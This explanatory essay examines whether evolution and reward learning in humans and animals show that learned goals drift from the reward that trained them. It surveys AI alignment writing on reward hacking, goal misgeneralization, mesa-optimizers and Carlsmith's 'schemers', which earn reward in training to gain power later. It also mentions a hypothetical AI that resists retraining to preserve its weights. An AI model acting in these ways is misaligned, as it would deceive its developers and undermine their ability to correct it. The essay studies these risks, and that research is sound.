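# Does human and animal motivation show whether learned goals stay aligned with the reward that trained them?

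## Reward signals, learned goals and what would count as evidence

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial systems pursue the aims their makers have in mind. This is difficult partly because nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system into it line by line. Instead, the system acts, a scoring procedure gives its behaviour a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. It is an open question whether the trained system then pursues what the score measured or something that merely accompanied it. Part of the debate concerns humans and animals. Natural selection shaped their drives, and their brains then train each individual by reward. Some writers on AI take the result as a warning that trained minds drift from their training signal, while others think it doesn't show this, or even shows the opposite.

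Suppose an owner gives her puppy a biscuit whenever it comes at her call, because she wants a dog that will turn back from the edge of a road. After a few weeks in the garden, the puppy comes every time. Several different goals would produce this behaviour, and nothing that happens in the garden shows which one the puppy has learned. It may want biscuits, in which case it will ignore her once it is full. It may have come to like being near her, and then it will come even when there is no biscuit. Or it may have fixed on the jacket in which she carries the biscuits, and it will follow anyone who wears it.

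### Intention, signal and goal

The debate often confuses three things that are distinct in the puppy example. The *designer's intention* is what the owner wants, a dog that comes back from the road. The *reward signal* is the quantity that the learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour, which here is whatever the biscuit sets off in the dog's brain, rather than the biscuit itself. The *learned goal* is the outcome the dog pursues, including in places where it had no training.

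How closely a learned goal matches the reward signal does not determine how closely it matches the trainer's intention. The dog that comes for company and the dog that follows the jacket have both departed from the reward, but the first gives its owner a better result than she trained for, while the second is no use to her. The dog that wants biscuits has stayed closest to the reward, yet it too stays at the roadside when it is full. A claim that a creature is "misaligned" is therefore incomplete until one knows what it is misaligned with.

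AI training has the same gaps. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards do not match its designer's actual preferences. In their example, human supervisors gave rewards to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it. Earning reward in a way the designers did not want is called *reward hacking*. In another of their examples, the reward was sound. An agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When testers reversed the proportions, the agent competently kept collecting keys, even though it had too few boxes to use most of them. This is *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent pursued a goal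 that had merely coincided with the rewarded one.

The claw could instead have learned to grasp balls, and kept grasping them even when the camera trick earned just as much reward. Its behavior would then have failed to track the reward in a way its designers would have wanted.

### How a reward changes a learner

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from reward. One of the field's central ideas is that the learner predicts reward and corrects its predictions. Sutton and Barto illustrate this in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of their standard textbook with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a thirty-minute drive. Twenty-five minutes later he is stuck in a jam and expects to need another twenty-five. He can already tell that thirty minutes was too optimistic and use the new estimate to correct the first, without waiting until he gets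 home.

In symbols, the learner holds a value estimate V(s) for each situation s, a prediction of how much reward will follow from it. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The first two terms together give the better-informed estimate because they include the reward the learner actually received and the estimated value of its new state. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where the step size α sets how far it moves.

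Suppose the puppy starts with all values at zero, a biscuit is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first trial the puppy reaches its owner and eats, and the episode ends. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of standing beside her rises to 5. The value of hearing the call stays at zero, because standing beside her still had a value of zero when the puppy set out. On the second trial the call leads to a state with a value of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the value of the call rises to 2.25, even though the call itself never came with a biscuit. With repetition the value of standing beside the owner approaches 10, the value of the call approaches 9, and the errors shrink toward zero. In a full system the errors also strengthen or weaken the actions that led to them.

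The reward r enters this calculation only as something that changes V. The equation doesn't require the learner to represent r or to want it, and some writers deny that trained agents pursue reward at all. The final values also wouldn't show which puppy the owner has, because her call could have a value of 9 whether the dog wants biscuits or has become attached to her.

Brains appear to do something similar. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 1997 report by Schultz, Dayan and Montague on neurons in the midbrains of macaques that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons behaved much like δ, firing more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, firing less when an expected reward failed to come, and not changing when a fully expected reward arrived. Later work added evidence that this firing causes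 learning. A rat that already expects food after one cue normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because there is no error left to learn from. But when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons with light, the rats did learn about the second cue. Dudhabhate and Costa rate the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. They also list results that do not fit, including learning that depends on dopamine when there is no reward at all, and they expect the field either to improve the theory considerably or to abandon it. An argument from animals to AI is therefore stronger if it relies only on the general finding that animals learn from surprising rewards than if it requires the equation to be exactly right.

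### Two different comparisons

Natural selection shaped what brains find rewarding. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues that only individuals who obtain the best rewards get through evolutionary selection, whether or not they are aware of the consequences of their actions. Selection acts on *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, those of its relatives. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, holds that selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the relative's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling (relatedness one half) only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

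This gives two places to look for a trainer, and two comparisons with AI.

| | Selection comparison | Lifetime-learning comparison | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | natural selection | the brain's reward system | the training algorithm |
| Signal | differences in inclusive genetic fitness | innate reward, as for food when hungry | the score given to the system's behaviour |
| What changes | gene frequencies, over generations | connections in one brain, over a lifetime | the numerical weights of a network |
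| Learned goal | evolved motives, such as hunger or lust | an individual's acquired wants | whatever the trained system steers towards |
| Designer's intention | none | none, unless a parent or trainer arranges the rewards | what the developers want |

An evolved motive such as a liking for sugar is a product of training in the selection comparison, but part of the training signal in the lifetime-learning comparison. A person who craves chocolate enough to harm their health and their chances of having children has drifted from fitness, but has followed innate reward faithfully. Two writers can therefore agree on every fact about this person and still draw opposite conclusions about whether learned goals stay aligned with the reward that trained them.

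The cell for intention is empty because evolution had no purpose that its signal could have expressed badly. The comparison with natural selection is therefore relevant only to the gap between signal and goal. It has no counterpart to the claw example, in which the signal failed to capture what the supervisors wanted.

The selection comparison grew out of a dispute within biology unrelated to AI. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, objected to colleagues who explained behaviour by showing that it maximised fitness in present conditions. They argued that because selection looks like goal-seeking, people treat evolution's "goal" as a goal of the organism. But no organism can observe fitness. Whether an infant devotes 12 or 14 per cent of its metabolism to its immune system at six months may affect its reproduction at the age of 42, but the infant cannot detect that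 effect at six months. Tooby and Cosmides call humans "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers" because organisms have mechanisms that worked in ancestral conditions and keep operating in new ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), from the Read the Sequences collection, brought the idea to readers interested in AI. Yudkowsky observed that a Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the tool has only its shape, while the purpose of turning screws is in the designer's mind. Taste buds were shaped by a long ancestry instead of a designer. He described them as sensors wired to reinforcement circuitry, which makes the organism want more of what it has just eaten. His example contains both comparisons, but the essay draws its conclusion from only one.

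The technical vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a thing has been optimised to do from what it optimises for itself. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, or it may run its own search, comparing possible plans against some objective, in which case it is called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one that the training algorithm (the "base optimizer") used to select it. Making those two objectives agree is the *inner alignment problem*, while making the training objective agree with what the programmers intend is the *outer alignment problem*. Inner alignment thus concerns the gap between signal and goal, but only where the goal is an objective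 the network explicitly represents and uses in its search. "Learned goal" is broader and covers anything the system reliably steers towards.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration, with selection as the base optimizer and brains as mesa-optimizers. A person's decision not to have children may be a case where the two objectives diverge. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Much of the later dispute is over readers who relied on it more heavily than they did.

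Tooby and Cosmides's own argument gives one reason not to rely too heavily on the evidence from animals. If no animal could ever have represented fitness, then the absence of animals that want it is weak evidence about goals that a learner could represent. As Ngo and colleagues point out, a language model trained on internet text can describe in some detail how developers train language models. Its own reward is therefore a possible goal for it, as fitness never was for a rat. This difference does not make the model safer, since pursuing the reward signal itself may also be a bad outcome.

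In 2022, alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued for comparing AI training with how people learn during their lifetimes. They pointed out that people already care about particular things in the world, such as dogs or diamonds. Something in each person's life must have led them to care, and researchers can look for it. Turner put little weight on evolution's record, partly because nobody is going to rerun evolution to build an AI. Critics replied that people treat one another tolerably because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat animals a good deal worse, so the mechanism might not carry over to a machine far more powerful than its makers. Defenders answered that researchers can't tell whether a mechanism will scale until they know what it is. No bird can lift a ton, for example, but the aerodynamics of birds carried over to aircraft that can.

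### When a case counts as evidence

A case supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Someone might start with even odds that training tends to produce drift, meaning that learned goals diverge from the reward signal in new conditions. An experimenter then names a motive and a new condition in advance, tests the animal, and finds drift. If that result had a probability of 0.6 if training tends to produce drift and 0.2 if it does not, the likelihood ratio is 3, and even odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent.

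Suppose someone searches all human and animal motives for one that no longer serves fitness. They will very probably find one, say with probability 0.9 if such mismatches are the rule and 0.85 if they are the exception. Finding one should then raise a 50 per cent probability that mismatches are the rule to only about 51 per cent, even if the example is vivid and entirely true.

Evidence from animals must also be discounted because their learning may not resemble AI training. Suppose there is a one-half chance that it does in the respect that matters, and that if it does not, the experimenter's result had a probability of 0.4 whatever is true of AI. Averaging the two possibilities gives the result a probability of 0.5 under one hypothesis about AI and 0.3 under the other, which lowers the 75 per cent to 62.5 per cent. Most disagreement about a particular case is about how large this discount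 should be.

Counting cases can also mislead, because their odds can be multiplied only if each case would be as informative after one has learned of the others. Ice cream, in Yudkowsky's example, holds more sugar, fat and salt than any food in the ancestral environment. Counting the three cravings as separate cases would give odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96 per cent. But if all three cravings have a single cause, the change from scarce to plentiful food, then anyone who knows about the sugar could have predicted the fat and the salt on either view, and the probability stays at 75 per cent. Agreement between species needs the same caution. Rats, monkeys and people inherited their dopamine systems from common ancestors, so a pattern that appears in all of them is not the result of three separate designs.

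One clear case is enough to prove that something is possible. Hubinger and colleagues treat human beings as something of an existence proof that an optimising process can produce minds with objectives different from the one it optimises for. *Reward Function Design*, a post about AI systems that learn by reinforcement, treats human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions produce motives that are not ruthless. Both can be right, because each claim is only about what is possible. Estimating how often drift happens requires a set of training histories chosen without regard to their outcomes. Human evolution is a single history, and it was not chosen that way, because the people discussing it are its products.

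Knowing the mechanism behind a result indicates where else to expect it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so training gives no reason to prefer one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might head for either. If the shared colour is the suspected cause, researchers can paint the training doors in several colours and see whether the agent still heads for red furniture. Experimenters can run equivalent tests on rats, and breeders can run them on lines of foxes or hens, but nobody can run them on the human past.

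## Human reproduction after contraception

Contraception is the standard example of a trained mind's goals diverging from the reward that trained it. For most of human history, couples who had sex regularly usually had children eventually, so a strong desire for sex helped spread the genes behind it. Reliable contraception broke that link, and hundreds of millions of people now use it to have sex without pregnancy.

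### The argument, and a treatment that replaces DNA

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a version of the argument in 2025 in *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that made their carriers leave more copies of those genes.
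2. The people who resulted want sex, status, friendship and children, all of which used to go along with leaving more copies.
3. Technology then let people have these things without leaving more copies, and they took the offer.
4. An AI trained to be friendly may likewise come to want things that merely went along with friendliness in training. With better technology it will find ways to get them that no human would call friendly.

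One argument that people don't simply want to spread their genes is based on sperm and egg banks. Anyone who wanted that above all would pay to donate as often as the banks allowed. Instead, the banks pay donors, and people compete much harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for chances to donate. Similarly, most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

One objection is that most people do want children and go to great trouble to have them. To separate the desire for children from the desire to spread genes, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The patient becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for longer, with no side effects or change of personality. A treated child no longer carries its parents' genes, so the child adds nothing to their genetic fitness.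 Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled with the treatment anyway, that some would hold out at first, and that it would become universal once it was cheap and reliable.

Like taking away the puppy's biscuits, this thought experiment removes one of two things that have always come together, to see which the subject still pursues. But nobody has faced this choice, so the result is a guess, and the evidence from the nearest real choices is more mixed. Couples adopt, or conceive with donated eggs or sperm, and they love the children. Many of them do so only after failing to have a child who is genetically theirs, so relatedness seems to matter to them. It may matter only because people want a child who takes after them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and that a handful may even care about their genes as such. They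 suspect that others who say they care about their genes mainly enjoy beating the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children if everyone had those.

Even if they are right about parents, their conclusion about AI needs a further argument, because human reproduction is direct evidence only for claims about humans. Soares has elsewhere separated two claims that people conflate here. He expects little dispute that humans fail to maximise fitness and regularly trade it for other things. He thinks few people, for example, would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that did the same job for their genes. He considers it more controversial that an AI which valued goodness the way humans value fitness would produce a bad future. His argument for this second claim is that goals which nearly agree in ordinary conditions can diverge widely when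 a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme.

### Whether small families pay off later

In the 2024 edition of its *World Population Prospects*, the United Nations estimated global fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself in the long run.

Low fertility doesn't by itself show that people's behavior no longer serves their reproductive fitness. Parents with few children can spend more on each of them, and children with a better start might have more children themselves. But for a couple with two children to end up with more grandchildren than a couple with four, their children would have to have, on average, more than twice as many children each.

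Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for such an effect in 1995, using a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They asked whether the men had the family sizes that would give them the most grandchildren. Children from larger families got less education and earned less. But this disadvantage did not reduce the children's own fertility in the way it would have to for small families to produce the most grandchildren.

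Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed more generations, using a Swedish cohort of 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929. People who had few children had more prosperous descendants, especially in families that were already well off, but they did not have more descendants. The number of children a person had was a good predictor of how many descendants they had in the long run.

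These findings are better evidence than an anecdote because the studies could have supported the opposite view, proposed by some evolutionary theorists, that small modern families maximise long-run fitness. Neither study was an experiment, however, and parents who choose large families may differ from others in ways, such as religion, that also affect how many children their own children have.

The people in the Swedish study, born between 1915 and 1929, had most of their children before the contraceptive pill went on sale in the 1960s. They were already limiting their families by older means, in a way that favoured their descendants' prosperity over the number of descendants. So the gap between human wants and fitness existed before the pill, which made it easier to see.

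### Counting people or asking what they want

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human history shows a success of alignment. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the good behaviour it learned in training fails to keep up. Cannell scores the human version of this leap by how many copies of human genes now exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. In his view, a real failure would have meant extinction. He grants that humans wouldn't be here if their ancestors had failed, but argues that if such failures were common, there should be ruins left by other intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any.

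Cannell put this more formally in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Let B be the score that human brains, with all their wants, would give to a state of the world, and let E be that state's score in terms of human genetic fitness. People have been changing the world to raise B for about 10,000 years, and the resulting world scores extremely high on E. He concludes that any gap between B and E has done little harm.

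His opponent in the dialogue, who writes as TekhneMakre, objected that selection within a species promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not necessarily genes that increase the total. A gene could help its carriers a little but slightly lower the whole population's reproduction with every extra copy. As an invented example, suppose carriers have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and the gene cuts everyone's offspring by 30 per cent once it is universal, and by proportionally less before then. In a population that was just replacing itself, the first carriers leave 1.1 offspring each and everyone else leaves 1. When half the population carries the gene, the figures are 0.935 and 0.85. Carriers have more offspring than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. Each generation is then only 0.77 times the size of the last, and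 the species eventually dies out.

Another commenter objected that this measure would count a gene as a success even if it shrank a population from a million to ten. Cannell pointed out that groups and species compete too. TekhneMakre agreed but argued that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species.

Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about whether motives matter, so a different way of counting would not settle their dispute. Cannell thinks it makes no difference why someone leaves no children, since in many species most individuals leave none. TekhneMakre thinks the reason is what matters, and points out that many people know they could have more children if they tried, but don't try. Cannell's counterexamples are men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, for little or no pay and in some cases by committing crimes. TekhneMakre agrees that most of these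 men really do pursue fitness, but thinks there are very few of them.

TekhneMakre also argues that the human population could have grown this large without anyone wanting it to. Technology gives people power over their surroundings, which is useful for almost any goal, and more people survive as a side effect. The population would have risen whether people wanted copies of their DNA or just wanted to eat well and see their children live. If that is right, the size of the population is about equally probable on either view of human motives, so it is weak evidence for either. It does count against anyone who expected a gap between wants and fitness to be ruinous immediately.

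The two also disagreed over whether predictions count as evidence. TekhneMakre expects people to score very low on fitness once they can do without DNA, and some people already hope for this. Cannell called it circular to use a predicted failure as evidence that failure is likely. That seems fair about the prediction, but what people say they want today is evidence that already exists.

Cannell's optimism about AI also depends on there being many AIs. He thinks a large population of agents, each only slightly aligned, can be well aligned as a whole because their differences average out. He estimated a 50 to 90 per cent chance that if a single medieval person took over the world by magic, the result would still score reasonably well on human fitness. He added that these odds still leave a high risk of doom.

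TekhneMakre eventually stopped calling humans "misaligned" with evolution, arguing that evolution has no goals for the future that anyone could fail to share. TekhneMakre instead used "selection-misalignment" to describe the gap between signal and learned goal, where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that plans and acts in pursuit of another.

### Whether evolution selected for fitness at all

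Kaj Sotala argued in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution never optimised humans for fitness. He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100, of which 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder breeds from all the moths with two copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none, and each of them passes on 100 gene copies. The pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness rather than fitness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he did it.

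Sotala argues that the traits favored by natural selection keep changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths better camouflaged and therefore more common, and cleaner air later reversed the change. Some bacteria benefit from making both a toxin and its antidote until all their rivals are immune. They then do better without the toxin, and later without the antidote too, after which the toxin becomes useful again.

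Sotala argues that selection gave people separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, among others, and a way of weighing these desires that depends on circumstances. He argues that a desire for sex was never enough, because an infant dies without active care. He also argues that limiting family size is not new. The ethnographic work he cites reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could work, wanted larger families. Sotala mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to the ways of foragers. If so, people still weigh these desires as they always did. In one 2022 survey Sotala cites, only 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children.

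He is cautious about drawing lessons for AI, but finds the evidence more reassuring than worrying. Training an AI to care about human values seems to him more like selecting people to care about their offspring than like optimising them for fitness, and parents have kept caring about their children even as human abilities have grown enormously.

A commenter accepted most of the biology but rejected the conclusion. The commenter argued that moths turn dark when dark moths survive better, so survival and reproduction are a better description of what selection favours than any list of colours. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing copies of itself may find that a tactic stops winning once its opponents learn to counter it, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout. The commenter also agreed that people have kept the drives they evolved with, but worried that those drives now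 have different consequences.

Sotala replied by distinguishing two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker version, in which a goal keeps operating regardless of what it was originally for, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have the intended effects once conditions have changed enough. But he rejects the stronger version, in which human history gives positive reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training goal until it is practically unrecognisable. The commenter thought the weaker version was enough.

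Sotala's figures on infanticide refute the simplest version of the story, in which desire for sex alone kept people reproducing until the pill arrived. But they don't show that foragers were reducing their fitness. A mother who tries to carry two small children through the jungle may lose both, so having fewer could leave her with more survivors. The Swedish families were under no such pressure, and their restraint left them with fewer descendants. If the same way of weighing desires is behind both cases, it may well have served fitness among the foragers but not among the Swedish families, which would be an instance of Sotala's weaker version.

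### What if people had wanted only fitness?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, asked what people would have concluded if humans cared only about preserving their genes. By analogy, they might have expected training to produce AIs that care only about preserving their own numerical weights. Such an AI would have reason to resist retraining. Garfinkel thinks this would be more worrying than finding that humans care about other things, so it seems backward to present the actual finding as a cause for alarm. He said the argument felt a little sophistic and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

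This reasoning relies on a sound principle of probability. If one possible result of a test would make a hypothesis more probable, the other result must make it less probable. But the human case bears on at least two different dangers. Human indifference to genes makes it a little less likely that an AI will pursue something like its own reward or preservation. The danger that an AI will end up with goals nobody foresaw becomes a little more likely, given the variety of human wants. Whether the human case is good or bad news overall depends on which danger seemed more likely beforehand and how serious each would be.

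Garfinkel also suggested looking at particular motives instead of fitness as a whole. People who killed at random often died or became outcasts as a result, and most people today have a strong aversion to killing. That outcome would partly satisfy a developer who wanted an AI that didn't kill. But the aversion gives way under strong incentives, a small minority barely have it, and it weakens when the method is unfamiliar, such as a drone strike instead of a rock. He considered giving the human case a B-minus as evidence about AIs rewarded for non-violence.

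Another researcher who replied thought even that was too generous, because AIs won't develop in anything like the human ancestral environment. He thought the real reason for concern was that many different goals would produce the behaviour seen in training, as with the puppy in the garden, and that this reason does not depend on evolution. Anyone who accepts this learns little more from human history, which is mainly useful as a counterexample for people who assume that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the one the trainer intended.

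### A fresh training run

The argument about contraception treats a modern person as a system trained on the savanna and deployed in a city. Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each human brain does its learning after birth. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes only one small change to the gene pool. When the person dies, that learning is lost, except for what culture passes on. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are therefore products of separate training runs, with similar starting conditions and very different experience.

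Suppose a breeder raises one puppy on a farm and its sister in a city flat, and the two behave differently as adults. We can infer little from this about how the farm dog would behave if it moved to the city. AI developers want to predict something like the effect of that move, because they train a network and then use the same network on new tasks. Pope accepts that human values are almost entirely out of line with fitness. He attributes this to the way evolution works, as a slow outer process that builds fast learners and then leaves them unsupervised, which he thinks no sensible developer would copy. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars.

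American regulators approved the pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. Learning that the pill existed and what it did was enough to let them separate sex from pregnancy, without a different childhood. Pope could correctly reply that adults keep learning, but an AI in use could also learn a new way to get something it already wants. The example shows that the same trained mind can stop serving fitness when new options appear, but not that the women drifted from what their own brains found rewarding.

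Other critics accept Pope's description and argue from the comparison with lifetime learning, in which evolution takes the place of the programmers who design the reward. Evolution "designed" curiosity, which led people to explore their surroundings and now leads their descendants to explore imaginary worlds in video games at home. Developers who write a reward function and then let a system learn in a changing world could get similar surprises. A related argument is that human reward circuitry hardly varies from one person to another, whereas AI developers still have to find a suitable reward, and their search may look much like evolution. Both arguments matter more for AIs that keep learning from reward after release than for those that are trained once and then left unchanged.

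Pope's distinction may also become less clear as AI agents do more. Developers could retrain agents periodically while the agents' tasks and knowledge changed faster than retraining could correct for. Humans are in a similar position, since selection still acts on them, but very slowly. The important factor would then be how fast conditions change compared with how fast training corrects for the change. One critic of Pope's position has said he would love to see someone model this.

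Much of Pope's essay is about sudden gains in ability. He allows that AI progress could still become very fast, through AIs doing AI research or seeking out their own training data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that Pope uses these same mechanisms to explain humans' sudden gain in ability. That may be a good point about speed, but it doesn't show that modern people have minds formed in an older environment.

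### Selection with technology frozen

People have always understood what a grandchild is, and grandchildren are a fairly good approximation to fitness, yet selection didn't produce people who plan their lives around having as many as possible. This counts against an argument that defenders of AI training sometimes make, that genes had no compact way of specifying a desire for fitness, whereas a modern AI has already picked up some understanding of kindness from what it has read. Selection may just need more time, especially now that contraception makes the difference between wanting sex and wanting children so important.

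If technology stayed at today's level while selection continued for much longer, contraceptives would remain available, and any inherited tendency to have children despite them would spread.

An inherited tendency to have more children could spread quickly. Suppose 5 per cent of people have three children per couple, everyone else has one and a half, and children always take after their parents. The ratio of the first group to the second starts at 1 to 19 and doubles every generation. After five generations it is 32 to 19, so the first group makes up about 63 per cent of the population. Real inheritance of family size is much weaker than that. Culture can also change faster than genes, so the thought experiment has to hold technology fixed to be informative.

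In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes AIs by what they want. His categories concern AI, but they suggest what sort of people might eventually result here:

- They might want the spread of their genes for its own sake, like an AI that pursues reward itself.
- They might want something that tracks fitness more closely than sex or status does, such as a large number of healthy children. The AI equivalent has a goal that differs from reward but earns as much of it as training can give.
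- They might want something else entirely, such as the power of their dynasty in centuries to come, and have many children as a means to it. The AI equivalent is a schemer, which earns reward in training so that it can gain power afterwards.

Cannell thinks some people already want to spread their genes, citing the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines. He argues that the genes behind such motives would inevitably become more common if other mechanisms failed too often. Sotala's account suggests a smaller change, in which people keep their current desires but give more weight to children. In Pope's account, selection would change the innate rewards, but what people wanted would still depend on what each of them learned growing up.

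Having children purely as a means to something else seems the least likely outcome, for two reasons that *Scheming AIs* gives in discussing AI. First, training proceeds by small changes, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him care about the distant future instead, though he notes that people have underestimated small steps before, as when they argued that eyes could not evolve. Second, people often do a job worse when they do it only for the sake of something else. In Carlsmith's example, a factory farm hires an animal lover who plans to donate his wages to animal welfare and a man who simply enjoys the work, and the second man will probably be more efficient. Similarly, someone who loves children will probably raise more of them than someone who has them for the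 sake of a dynasty, although an AI might not have this weakness.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests that selection would produce a closer proxy. People in the frozen world can already adopt children or use donated eggs, so selection would work against being equally content with a child who isn't genetically one's own. It might well produce people with an intense desire for children conceived from their own eggs and sperm. But the treatment that replaces DNA doesn't exist in that world, so selection couldn't act on how people would respond to it. If technology then began advancing again and someone invented the treatment, these devoted parents might be the first to want it for their children.

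## Simulated creatures whose rewards were evolved

Computer scientists can use simulations to study why evolution gave people drives for food and sex but no desire for fitness. They put simulated creatures that learn from reward into an artificial world, define fitness there, and use evolution or a systematic search to find the rewards that work best. In most of these experiments, a reward for fitness itself is not the best one, which makes its absence from animals less puzzling.

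### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. According to Mitchell and Forrest's *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993), each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which was inherited and fixed for life, scored how good the agent's situation was. The action network chose the next move. Its initial settings were inherited, but the agent changed them by learning. After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one and used the difference as its reward signal.

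An agent's genes set what it found rewarding, and it learned from experience how to act on those rewards. The program contained no fitness score. Agents whose inherited rewards led them to learn useful habits lived longer and left more offspring.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations survived. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

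In early generations, nearly all agents inherited the evaluation that being near food is good, while their inborn tendencies to move towards food varied. Later, the inborn tendencies became uniform and the evaluations began to vary. Ackley and Littman took this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that each generation once had to learn gradually becomes inborn. Agents that approached food from birth no longer needed to find it rewarding. This suggests that selection maintains an innate reward only while learning from it affects survival, though Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

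### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into an optimisation problem, which they developed with Jonathan Sorg the following year in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The problem is to find the reward function that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where w ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩

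Here A is the learner, R is the set of reward functions it could have, and P is a probability distribution over the worlds it might be born into. The learner receives a reward function r from R, then lives and learns in a world w drawn from P. This produces a life history h, which the fitness function F scores. The expected fitness of r is the average score over many lives and worlds, and the optimal reward r* is the one with the highest expected fitness. The learner learns only from r, not from F.

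One candidate for r is fitness itself. If F counts children, the fitness-based reward is 1 at each birth and 0 the rest of the time. The optimal reward cannot do worse than this one, because it is chosen from a set that includes it. Whether another reward does better depends on the learner. An animal that found only births rewarding would get no feedback about eating until it had survived to adulthood, and most such animals would starve first.

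### A world with food and water

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed from world to world. The agent gained one point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Eating removed hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

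The agents learned by a relative of the prediction-error rule that the puppy followed, keeping a value estimate for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and ran agents with each of them for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These are the values of the best one:

| State | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
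|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

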